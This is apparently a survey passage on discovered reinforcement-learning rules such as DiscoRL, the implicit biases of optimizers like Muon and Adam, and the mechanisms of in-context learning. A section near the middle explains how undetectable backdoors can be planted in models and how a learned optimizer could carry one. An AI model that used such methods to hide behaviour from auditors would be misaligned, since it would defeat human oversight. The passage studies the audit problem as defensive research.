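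The prediction targets get credit less directly. Changing $\hat y$ changes what the agent predicts, but it changes the reward only if the meta-network later receives the new prediction as input and outputs a different policy target. In the small agent above, the prediction targets would get no credit from a single update, so the outer loop has to span several updates.

Differentiating through the agent's updates takes a lot of memory, because the standard method stores the agent's parameters and activations for every update. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reorders the calculation of the second derivatives, which cuts the memory for stored activations by up to 95%. DiscoRL uses this technique, but the 20 updates it differentiates through are still a tiny part of a lifetime of 20 to 200 million environment steps. The meta-gradient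 gives no direct credit for benefits that appear after those updates. Short unrolls cause the same problem for learned optimizers.

### Atari and the benchmarks beyond it

Oh and colleagues meta-trained a first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents on those games from scratch. The agents' interquartile mean score was 13.86, higher than with any earlier rule. This measure averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player 1. The Atari score is weak evidence of meta-generalization because the outer loop had optimized the rule for these same games.

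The results on other benchmarks are better evidence. Without further meta-training, Disco57 beat PPO and MuZero, a hand-designed method that plans ahead, on the 16 ProcGen games, whose levels are randomly generated. It also did well on the survival game Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. The researchers then added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional tasks to the meta-training set. The resulting rule, Disco103, did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. These included Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban, none of which was used to meta-train either rule. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

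When Oh and colleagues ran the same procedure on 57 grid-world tasks, the resulting rule performed much worse on Atari than Disco57. Part of that gap is expected because Disco57 was meta-trained on the test games. Disco103's improvement over Disco57 on the three unseen benchmarks is better evidence that varied, complex environments produce more general rules.

### Random games as training material

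If the quality of a rule depends on the environments used to discover it, researchers need many environments. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) generated them with random neural networks. In each game, one network computes the next state from the current state and one of four actions. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches that of a random strategy, and the other half is a random score for the new state. Gaspard kept only games in which an agent could learn to beat simple repeated patterns of actions. He then ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure on 16 of these games with small agents, using about 616 GPU-hours.

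The test covered 26 games: the 16 from meta-training, four other random games and six human-designed games. On all 26, agents trained with the discovered rule scored higher on average than agents trained with the same meta-network at its random starting weights. But DQN, a hand-designed rule that learns the value of each action, did better on most of the random games and on all six human-designed ones.

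GREMLIN was also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297. The other two scored 19 and 34, below the average of 150 for agents trained with the random starting weights. Since Gaspard ran the discovery procedure only once, nobody knows how often it would produce a rule at least this good.

The same experiment included Disco103, which beat DQN on only two of the six human-designed games. On Breakout, one of the games used in its meta-training, it scored 1.55, barely above the random meta-network's 1.42 and far below DQN's 9.18. Gaspard's agents were small, took in the console's memory instead of images, and trained for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in the *Nature* article. A rule that worked on a game may therefore fail on the same game with a different agent or less training.

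### What the predictions contain

Oh and colleagues examined what Disco57's agents were predicting. The predictions changed sharply before large rewards and before changes in the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. The predictions contained more information about these upcoming events than the agent's policy and value estimate did.

The researchers also found evidence of bootstrapping. When they altered an agent's predictions for later states, the meta-network's targets for earlier states changed strongly. When they prevented bootstrapping by zeroing the predictions used to compute prediction targets, performance fell substantially. It fell further when they also zeroed the predictions used to compute the policy target. The predictions therefore influence how the agent changes its behaviour, and are more than a side task that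 helps it learn.

A probe can show that a vector contains information about large rewards, but the vector may also contain information nobody tested for. Each prediction vector in the released rule has 600 numbers, and no one has worked out what most of them represent. The experiments also don't explain how the meta-network gets from an expected reward to a particular policy target. They covered only Disco57, as Luo (2026) points out in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, while the rule Google DeepMind released is Disco103.

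### Disco103 beside learning partners

Disco103 was discovered in environments where only the agent was learning. In November, in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested it in cooperative tasks where the agent's partner also learns, so the agent's situation keeps changing. They compared it with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO.

On short runs of a navigation task, the Disco103 team's return rose by 1.07. Luo and Li then paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained policy. With that partner, the agent's return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the partner's learning and the pair's adjustment to each other accounted for the entire gain. MAPPO had also learned less than its team scores suggested. In a flocking task, its team return rose by 1.46, but its return with ten unfamiliar partners rose by 0.25. The corresponding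 gains for Disco103 were 1.45 and 0.80.

With eight times as much training on navigation, Disco103 overtook MAPPO in return with unfamiliar partners, gaining 1.38 compared with MAPPO's 1.25. But it completed the task with those partners only 46% of the time, compared with 95% for MAPPO. The task counts as complete only if both agents reach their goals, and Disco103 teams often got close without reaching them.

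Disco103's most favourable result came from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen:

| Average return | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| With the partner it trained with | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| With ten unfamiliar partners | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| With the same ten, before any training | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| With the two scripted partners among the ten | 47.2 | 11.5 |

MAPPO agents learned a routine that worked with their own partner but got in the way of others. They and their unfamiliar partners collided or blocked each other 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103 agents. But training made both kinds of agent worse with unfamiliar partners. About 95% of the Disco103 agents' score with unfamiliar partners came from the two scripted ones, which follow a competent cooking procedure. Their advantage therefore came mostly from disturbing a competent cook less, and they had learned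 little about cooking with their own partner.

Luo and Li attribute some of Disco103's behaviour to the rule not accounting for how its updates will change what the partner learns next. Ordinary MAPPO doesn't account for this either, so the omission can't explain the differences between the two. But Disco103 depended much more on its partner's experience. When the partner in the flocking task learned from separate data instead of from their joint play, Disco103's average return during training fell from 0.31 to −0.44, while MAPPO's stayed at about 0.46.

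### Why predictions make a rule harder to audit

OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning that Luo and Li also tested, keeps PPO's hand-written loss and changes only the parameter updates. A reviewer can compute the gradient of that loss, check whether the updates roughly follow it, and limit their size. In contrast, DiscoRL's loss mostly measures the distance between the agent's outputs and targets that the rule itself produces, so a low loss shows only that the agent has matched the targets, which may be poor.

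People can also detect errors in an ordinary value estimate by comparing it with the rewards that follow. No such comparison exists for $y$ and $z$, so if they drift during training, an auditor can't tell whether the drift is an error or useful learning. Even uninformative predictions may matter. Luo and Li report that the predictions were almost uniform throughout multi-agent training, yet removing their loss terms made the agents' policies narrow too early.

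The predictions also feed back into the rule, so testing one update at a time is not enough. The same experience can lead to different targets depending on the agent's earlier predictions and the meta-network's memory. Luo studied this memory in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, by multiplying all rewards by a constant. Disco103 agents learned the game well with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo reset the memory to zero after every update. The lower limit of 0.001 is uncertain because unaltered agents averaged 0.68 at that setting in another experiment, below Luo's success threshold of 0.8.

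Luo then gave new agents at the 0.001 setting the memory of an agent that had trained with rewards a million times larger. They scored 0.53 when the memory could adjust afterwards, but 0.02 when Luo restored the foreign memory after every update. With a memory from an agent trained at the same reward scale, new agents scored about 0.9 either way. The rule's weights were identical in all these cases, so an auditor could not have found the difference by inspecting the weights alone. In a simplified version of Breakout, resetting the memory made no such difference, so an auditor can't assume the memory has the same role in every task.

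Researchers can also easily mistake the effect of another part of the system for an effect of the rule. When Luo reversed the controls of Catch halfway through training, Disco103 recovered far better than DQN, with an average score 0.52 higher. But DQN was still learning from a large store of experience collected before the change. When its store was the same size as Disco103's, DQN scored 0.09 higher.

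Some checks still work. People can compare DiscoRL's ordinary value estimates with real returns, and Adam still limits the length of each step. They can also measure the return itself, which is the final test for any rule. This applies to PPO too, since its loss is not a dependable measure of progress either. But people can trace a bad PPO update to a term in a short formula, while they need experiments like Luo's to find the cause of a bad Disco103 update. Those experiments have so far succeeded only in small games. When Luo tried full-scale Atari Pong on a limited budget, none of the 30 agents learned to play, so Luo had no competent behaviour to examine.

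## What a learning rule leaves behind in the model it trains

A large neural network can usually fit its training data in many ways, because it has more parameters than the data can determine. The learning rule influences which of these solutions training reaches. Researchers call this influence the rule's implicit bias, because the loss doesn't specify it. Two models with equal training losses can therefore behave differently on new inputs, and their training curves won't show the difference.

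### Two exact solutions to one problem

Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and predicts $au + bv$ for an input $(u, v)$. Its only training example is the input $(2, 1)$ with the correct answer 15. The loss and its gradient are

$$f(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2a + b - 15)^2, \qquad \nabla f = (2a+b-15)\,(2,\,1)$$

The loss is zero for every pair with $2a + b = 15$. The gradient for $a$ is always twice the gradient for $b$, so gradient descent from zero changes $a$ twice as much as $b$ and ends at $(6, 3)$. A sign-based update uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so it changes both parameters equally. If its steps shrink over time, it ends at $(5, 5)$. Both solutions fit the example exactly, but on the new input $(1, -1)$, gradient descent's model predicts 3 and the sign-based one predicts 0.

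Adam also moves along the line $a = b$, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$, because its division cancels the constant factor of two between the gradients. Lion without weight decay also follows this line. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves a more general result for linear models with one training input. When training starts from zero, sign descent finds the solution whose largest entry is as small as possible, out of all the exact solutions, which fit the data equally well. A simplified Muon finds the one with the smallest top singular value, which in this example is gradient descent's $(6, 3)$.

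Neural networks' solutions can be connected in a similar way, even though the networks aren't linear. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes a path through parameter space from a language model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. On text like the training data, the loss along the path never rose much above a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. On other kinds of text, some models partway along did better than that average.

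### Robustness and shortcuts

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should also design them for the kind of solution they reach. In one test, networks learned three scrambled versions of the same digit images, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, a hand-designed optimizer that accounts for interactions between parameters, retained what they had learned from the earlier versions better than those trained with SGD or AdamW. The networks were tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues call their examples akin to thought experiments.

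Larger experiments followed. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained image classifiers and tested them on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images:

| Accuracy on corrupted images | Muon | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 55.8% | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| ResNet-18, a convolutional network | 32.2% | 28.5% | 31.9% |

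Muon also did better than Adam on text with typing errors. However, Ruan and colleagues gave each optimizer the same training budget and did not match the models' accuracy on clean inputs, so part of Muon's lead may come from training better models overall.

The two groups also interpret the networks' internal activity differently. Networks trained with Shampoo used fewer independent directions to represent their inputs, which Pascanu and colleagues connect with less forgetting. Networks trained with Muon used more, which Ruan and colleagues connect with better transfer to new tasks. An auditor therefore could not take either pattern alone as a sign of a good model.

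Some comparisons of optimizers found almost no difference in kind between the models they trained. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers trained language models with Muon and Adam from the same starting parameters and on the same data. After 10,000 steps, the two models' losses differed by about 0.07 on nearly every batch of ordinary validation text, so neither model specialized in text that the other handled badly. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports that Muon gave a 130-million-parameter model slightly lower pretraining loss but no advantage on seven tasks, where mean accuracy differed by 0.3 points.

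These tests would miss a model that relies on a shortcut, meaning a clue that works in the training data but not elsewhere. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a single pixel to each image of a digit, and the pixel's position gave away the answer. Models trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than models trained with Muon. When the pixel was brighter, the result reversed, and the Muon models resisted the shortcut better. The researchers attribute this to gradient descent learning the strongest pattern first, while Muon learns strong and weak patterns at similar rates. Their explanation also fits *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), in which models trained with Adam relied less on a coloured patch than models trained with SGD. The ranking of optimizers by resistance to shortcuts therefore depends on how strong the shortcut is.

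In another test by Dragutinović and colleagues, small transformers learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The transformer trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon could not, although it had learned the training sequences. The researchers built these tasks to expose the difference, and they don't know how much it matters in large models.

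### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a good test of what an optimizer leaves behind, because the next optimizer starts from the weights the first one produced. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 models with AdamW or Muon and fine-tuned them on maths, instructions and code. Models that learned the same amount in fine-tuning forgot less of their pretraining when both stages used the same optimizer. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that, at the same fine-tuning loss, Muon-based methods caused 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one model pretrained with AdamW and 2.1 times as much in another.

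Whether this forgetting harms the finished model is less clear. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models with seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon updates, then fine-tuned each model with all seven. Using the same mixture in both stages reduced forgetting of the pretraining text but made no consistent difference on six benchmarks. When they continued pretraining instead of fine-tuning, keeping the same mixture seemed to help at a fixed step size, but the advantage disappeared once they tuned the step size for each pair of mixtures.

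Their results with more pretraining data support this conclusion less well:

| Pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning with AdamW | With Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

With 24 billion tokens, fine-tuning with Muon helped the model pretrained with Muon and the one pretrained with AdamW by similar amounts. With 193 billion, it helped only the Muon-pretrained model, as would be expected if using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning were beneficial. However, switching to Muon did not make the AdamW-pretrained model worse.

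The fine-tuning data also seem to matter. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, a language model pretrained with AdamW, on maths alone. It solved 61.7% of school maths problems when fine-tuned with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a broad mixture of data, Muon was slightly ahead on the same test, at 52.3% against 50.4%.

Researchers have traced some forgetting to $\epsilon$, a constant that Kingma and Ba included in Adam to prevent division by zero. A language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, in its vocabulary. Tokens that hardly appear in the fine-tuning data still receive tiny gradients that push their probabilities down. If these gradients are steady, Adam turns them into almost full steps. With a constant gradient of $10^{-6}$ and the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the step is 99% of the learning rate $\alpha$.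 With an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$, it would be 1%. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that raising $\epsilon$ only for the output parameters of such tokens removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven settings, without harming learning of the new task.

### Unlearning that compression reverses

There seem to be no direct comparisons of how optimizers affect refusals or deception. The closest evidence concerns unlearning, training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as private data or dangerous instructions. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used several optimizers to make language models forget text from books and news articles. Immediately afterwards, the models had forgotten the text roughly equally well. The researchers then compressed the models by storing each weight in four bits, a common way to save memory.

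Much of the forgotten text came back in models trained with Adam, and even more in those trained with Sophia, an optimizer that also uses curvature information. Much less came back in models trained with a version of Adam that keeps only the signs of its updates. Lang and colleagues suggest that cruder updates lead to solutions that are harder to disturb. The usual measurements showed no difference between the models until someone changed the weights, which matters for safety testing.

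### What the meta-objective leaves open

Discovered rules have implicit biases too, and the outer loop selects for good biases only if the meta-objective measures their effects. In the two-parameter example, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 reaches $(6, 3)$, and one step of the sign-based update with a step size of 5 reaches $(5, 5)$. Any meta-objective based on training loss gives both rules the same score, and it would give that score to a rule that reached $(100, -185)$ in one step. That solution also fits the example exactly, but it predicts 285 for the input $(1, -1)$.

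In a linear model, gradient descent that starts from zero can only reach parameters that are combinations of the training inputs. A neural network that computes the updates isn't restricted this way unless its designers build the restriction in. Celo2 fixes the size of each update, which limits how far the parameters can move in one step but not where they can end up after thousands of steps.

Even a small search over one ordinary setting can choose a value that leaves the model worse after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, but the models with the two higher values did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. An outer loop that scored pretraining loss would have chosen 0.1. It could also miss an improvement like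 *Nexus* (2026), a modified optimizer that reached nearly the same pretraining loss as the original but did better on later tasks.

People didn't choose SGD or Adam for their implicit biases either, though they have learned about some of them through long use. A discovered rule's bias can also be helpful. VeLO's may have been on ImageNet, where the models it trained did better on new images than their training loss suggested.

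### Meta-training for robustness

People can put any measurable property in the meta-objective. By 2018, some of the researchers who later built VeLO had meta-trained a learned optimizer for validation loss. *Using learned optimizers to make models robust to input noise* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to robustness. Its optimizer trained a small image classifier only on clean images, and the outer loop scored the classifier on noisy ones. The optimizer therefore had to learn a way of training on clean data that made the classifier robust to noise.

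This worked well for the simplest kind of noise. At the noise level used in meta-training, the classifier had a lower loss than one trained with Adam on images with the same noise. At higher noise levels, training with Adam on noisy images worked better.

The researchers then meta-trained on seven kinds of corruption and tested on two others. To separate the effect of the new meta-objective from that of a more flexible optimizer, they also meta-trained an optimizer for validation loss on clean images. The optimizer meta-trained for robustness did better than this one on images seen through frosted glass, but worse on images with fog. Training directly on corrupted images helped far more than changing the meta-objective. The 2019 experiments show that an outer loop can select for robustness, but they were small and each optimizer was specific to its task, so they don't show that the result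 would generalize widely.

### Rules from an untrusted source

The unwanted behaviour described so far is unintended, but a malicious trainer could also plant a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key get the output they want by slightly changing an input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses.

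One proof shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient test can distinguish it from the original by querying the two. Hidden test sets would therefore not reveal the backdoor. The other proof shows that a backdoor can be undetectable even to people who can inspect the weights and training data, but only in two simple types of model built on random features. It assumes that certain problems are hard to solve, involving lattices for one type and hidden structure in random graphs for the other. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. This second proof does not extend to deep networks trained with Adam.

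Neither theorem applies directly to an untrusted learning rule. The trainer in the proofs controls the finished model, while someone who supplies only a rule usually doesn't choose the architecture, data or starting weights. The user can also examine the rule, whereas the detector in the proofs never sees the tampered training procedure. A formula as short as Lion has little room for a hidden mechanism, but a large learned optimizer has much more because it sets every parameter through weights that people can barely interpret. An attack through a learning rule therefore remains possible but unproven.

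The defences are incomplete in both cases. A cryptographic proof that training followed the agreed algorithm does not help if the attacker supplied the algorithm, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that providers of expertise are much harder to check than providers of computing power. Further training with a trusted rule may not remove a backdoor, because some backdoors provably survive further gradient descent. Adding random noise to inputs can neutralize a backdoor only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input will be.

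## In-context learning as an algorithm inside a trained model

The learning rules covered so far change a model's weights. In-context learning instead takes place in the activations, while the model processes its input. For example, if a prompt gives two French words with their English translations and then a third French word, a language model will usually translate the third word.

Claims about in-context learning can concern a model's behaviour or its mechanism, and the two are easily confused. The behavioural claim is that the model's predictions improve with more examples as a learning algorithm's would. The mechanistic claim is that the model's activations carry out a particular algorithm, such as gradient descent. Prompts alone are enough to test the behavioural claim, but testing the mechanistic one also requires evidence from inside the model. Knowing the mechanism would be more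 useful, because people could then work out how the model will respond to untried prompts.

The behavioural definition is broad enough that even ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line, counts as an in-context learner, since it takes in examples and returns a prediction (*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, 2023). Transformers are unusual because training on many prompts produced the algorithm.

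### One attention layer and one gradient step

Suppose the input holds examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a linear function, followed by a new input $x_q$. A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w\cdot x_q$. If gradient descent starts from zero and takes one step of size $\alpha$ on the squared error, the result is

$$f(w) = \tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad w_1 = \alpha\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad w_1\cdot x_q = \alpha\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

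An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ at each example and a query $q$ at the new input. In the simplest version, linear attention, the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)$$

If the layer's weights make $k_i = x_i$, $q = x_q$ and $v_i = \alpha y_i$, the two sums are identical. Von Oswald and colleagues worked out this match by hand in 2022.

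The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the line $y = 2x$. The gradient at a weight of zero is $-(1\times2 + 2\times4) = -10$, so a step of size 0.1 moves the weight to 1, and the model predicts 3 for the input 3. The attention layer gets the same prediction without computing a weight, by adding $0.1\times2\times(1\times3) = 0.6$ and $0.1\times4\times(2\times3) = 2.4$. The correct answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway there from 0.

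A second layer can take another step of gradient descent if the first layer also subtracts from each answer the part that the current weight already predicts. With a weight of 1, the remainders are 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5, the same value that a second step of gradient descent would give.

This shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* (Ahn et al., 2023) proves that training favours them in one case. For a single linear attention layer trained on random linear regression problems, the weights with the lowest possible loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient differently in different directions. For deeper models, the paper proves only that some of the weights at which the training gradient is zero carry out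 one such step per layer.

Whether a transformer learns to perform gradient descent in context also depends on its training data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyses a one-layer linear transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence. It gives a condition on the data under which the model learns to perform a step of gradient descent, and shows that without this condition the trained model generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

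Practical transformers use softmax attention, which turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, showed that a softmax layer can also carry out a gradient step for classification tasks. The step gives more weight to examples near the new input and is smaller when many examples are close to it. The small models they trained on artificial classes used this solution.

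*Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that fits curves in context. Its early attention layers compute powers of each input, such as $x^2$ and $x^3$, and a final layer approximates the least-squares fit on these powers. Hsu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so their proof shows that a transformer can do this, but not whether ordinary training produces one that does.

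### Learners trained from scratch

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, tested the behavioural claim on a transformer with 9.5 million parameters. Each training prompt contained examples of a new random linear function of 20 variables, and the model had to predict each value from the examples before it. The model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples, the smallest number that determines the function.

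Memorizing training functions can't explain this result. The model saw 32 million functions in training, and even the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2.

The same method produced transformers that learn small decision trees from examples. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a popular hand-designed method. These trees depend only on the signs of the inputs, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs. Much of the transformer's lead probably came from learning such regularities in training, where every tree had the same form.

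Outside the training conditions, how closely the transformer matched least squares depended on what was changed. Multiplying all the inputs by 3 makes no difference to least squares, but it raised the transformer's error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58. Multiplying the function's coefficients by 3 raised the error only to 0.028. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier tests that the model performs least squares would have greatly underestimated its error on the rescaled inputs.

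### Different algorithms, same answer

One gradient step answers 3 in the two-example problem, but so do quite different procedures. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of strength 5, its weight is $10/(5+5) = 1$. A model that saw only the weights 1 and 5 in training, and picks whichever fits the examples better, also settles on 1. A third example, (4, 8), separates them:

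| Procedure | Prediction for input 3 from two examples | From three examples |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 0.1 | 3 | 12.6 |
| Ridge regression with strength 5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Choice between the weights 1 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Least squares | 6 | 6 |

The gradient step now overshoots because the extra example raises the curvature from 5 to 21, which makes a step size of 0.1 too large.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with several textbook methods over many prompts. Some prompts contained too few examples to determine the function, which is where the methods' predictions differ most. On functions of eight variables, a 16-layer model's predictions closely matched those of least squares for almost any number of examples. When the examples were noisy, the model's predictions instead matched those of ridge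 regression with the optimal penalty strength for that amount of noise.

The algorithm that best matched the models' behavior also changed with depth. One-layer models most resembled a single gradient step, though not very closely. Models with two to four layers behaved most like ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers behaved most like least squares.

To look for the mechanism, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks called probes to read intermediate quantities from a model's activations. The probes could read the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need, from around layer 7, and the fitted weights from around layer 12. A textbook calculation would produce them in the same order. But reading a quantity with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, and many algorithms compute both quantities, so the finding doesn't single out one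 algorithm.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), by some of the researchers behind the 2022 derivation, extends the idea to next-token prediction, the objective used to train language models. The researchers propose that a transformer fits a small linear model to the sequence so far and updates it by gradient descent as each token arrives. They found such updates in small transformers trained on simple artificial sequences. The internal objective of these mesa-optimizers is a squared error on the current input, so the finding provides little evidence about whether a model could have goals of its own.

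### Bayesian inference and Newton's method

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible function before any examples are seen, and reweights the functions by how well they fit the examples. Training on squared error favors models that predict the weighted average of the functions' outputs, with the training distribution as the prior. For noisy linear functions with normally distributed coefficients, this average equals the ridge regression prediction.

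The Bayesian account therefore specifies which answers a well-trained model should give, but the model could compute them in many ways. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, the account fits the large models well. It fits the shallow models less well because they had too few layers to compute the optimal answer and computed a cruder one instead.

A second challenge to gradient descent concerns speed. In 2023, Fu and colleagues reported that trained transformers improve from layer to layer at about the pace of an iterative form of Newton's method, which uses curvature as well as the gradient. For the two-example problem, where the curvature is 5, this method repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of $1/5$:

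$$M \leftarrow M(2 - 5M), \qquad w = 10M$$

Starting from $M = 0.1$, the Newton method's successive predictions for the input 3 are 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98. Gradient descent gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. After $k$ improvements, the Newton method reaches the same prediction as gradient descent does after $2^k$ steps, so a transformer with few layers would benefit greatly from implementing something like it.

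The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since von Oswald and colleagues had also found that their deeper models beat plain gradient descent by correcting for curvature. The difference still matters to an auditor because a fixed-step gradient method and a curvature-corrected one respond differently to inputs of an unusual size.

### Pretrained language models

Most of these small models were trained only on examples followed by a question, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text and acquire the ability to learn in context as a by-product. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that proofs about what transformers can simulate do not show what language models do.

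Shen and colleagues tested LLaMa-7B, a language model from 2023, on four text classification tasks. The model received up to eight examples, either in its prompt or as training data for gradient descent. Gradient descent made 200 passes over the examples and updated either the whole model or only the value weights of one layer. The researchers compared the ten tokens that each version gave the highest probability. Prompting and gradient descent produced clearly different lists, while two prompts with the same examples in a different order produced much more similar ones.

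Gradient descent also learned less from the same data. It sorted news articles by topic with 42% accuracy after training on 8 examples and 69% after 512. Shen and colleagues report that prompting did about as well with far fewer examples.

Another objection is that a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that order does matter when gradient descent takes the examples one at a time. Shen and colleagues compared the prompted model with such variants too and found it still considerably more sensitive to order.

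Shen and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence against the claim that prompting a language model is equivalent to fine-tuning it. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the language model takes gradient steps on a small model hidden in its activations, because nobody knows where that small model would be and the researchers could test only a few guesses. Their stronger objection is to the hand-built weights, which would require over 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero in a model of LLaMa's size, far more than actually are.

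Language models may also use examples partly to recognize a task they already know. Garg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompts worked on some tasks even when the examples had random answers. A method that fitted those answers would have learned nothing useful from them.

### Abilities that depend on the variety of tasks

The procedure that chose between the weights 1 and 5 is a simple example of a strategy that transformers learn. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues call it the memorizing predictor in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). It assumes that every prompt comes from a task seen in training, whereas the generalizing predictor assumes that the task is a new draw from the distribution that produced the training tasks. On data from $y = 2x$, a memorizing predictor limited to the weights 1 and 5 puts more probability on 1 with every example, and its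 error never shrinks.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of problem, varying the number of tasks and the length of training. The models behaved like the memorizing predictor when trained on few tasks and like the generalizing one when trained on many. Garg and colleagues had seen a similar effect. Their model could learn new linear functions to some extent after training on 1,000 distinct functions, and nearly as well as the original model after training on 10,000.

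At intermediate numbers of tasks, the models first generalized and later memorized, so longer training removed an ability they had already gained. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing gives a lower training loss, but it is a more complex solution, and neural networks tend to find simple solutions first. As training continues, the lower loss matters more. Their formula for this trade-off has three adjustable numbers and predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The formula does not use the network's weights, so it explains which strategy the model adopts but not how the network carries it out.

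In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) identify the mechanism for sequences that each came from one of $K$ randomly generated Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. To find out how two-layer transformers predicted the next state, they replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed.

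Memorizing and generalizing used different circuits. The generalizing circuit is an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and attends to what came after them. The memorizing circuit pools the whole sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, and later layers use this summary to retrieve stored probabilities.

Two thresholds in the number of chains, $K$, determine which circuit a network ends up with. Below the lower threshold, the memorizing circuit forms before the induction head can, and the network never learns to generalize well. Above the upper threshold, there seem to be too many chains for the network to store, and generalization lasts. Between the two, the network generalizes for a while and then memorizes. The time before it memorizes grows as $K$ approaches the upper threshold, becoming about four times as long each time the remaining distance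 halves.

In this middle range, the training loss keeps falling while performance on new chains gets worse, so a developer who watches only the training loss would miss the problem. Tests on unseen tasks would reveal it, but only if the developer repeats them, because a model that passes at one checkpoint may fail at a later one. These networks are tiny and their data artificial, and it is unclear where a language model trained on varied text would fall relative to the thresholds. Such a model could also generalize on some kinds of task and memorize others.

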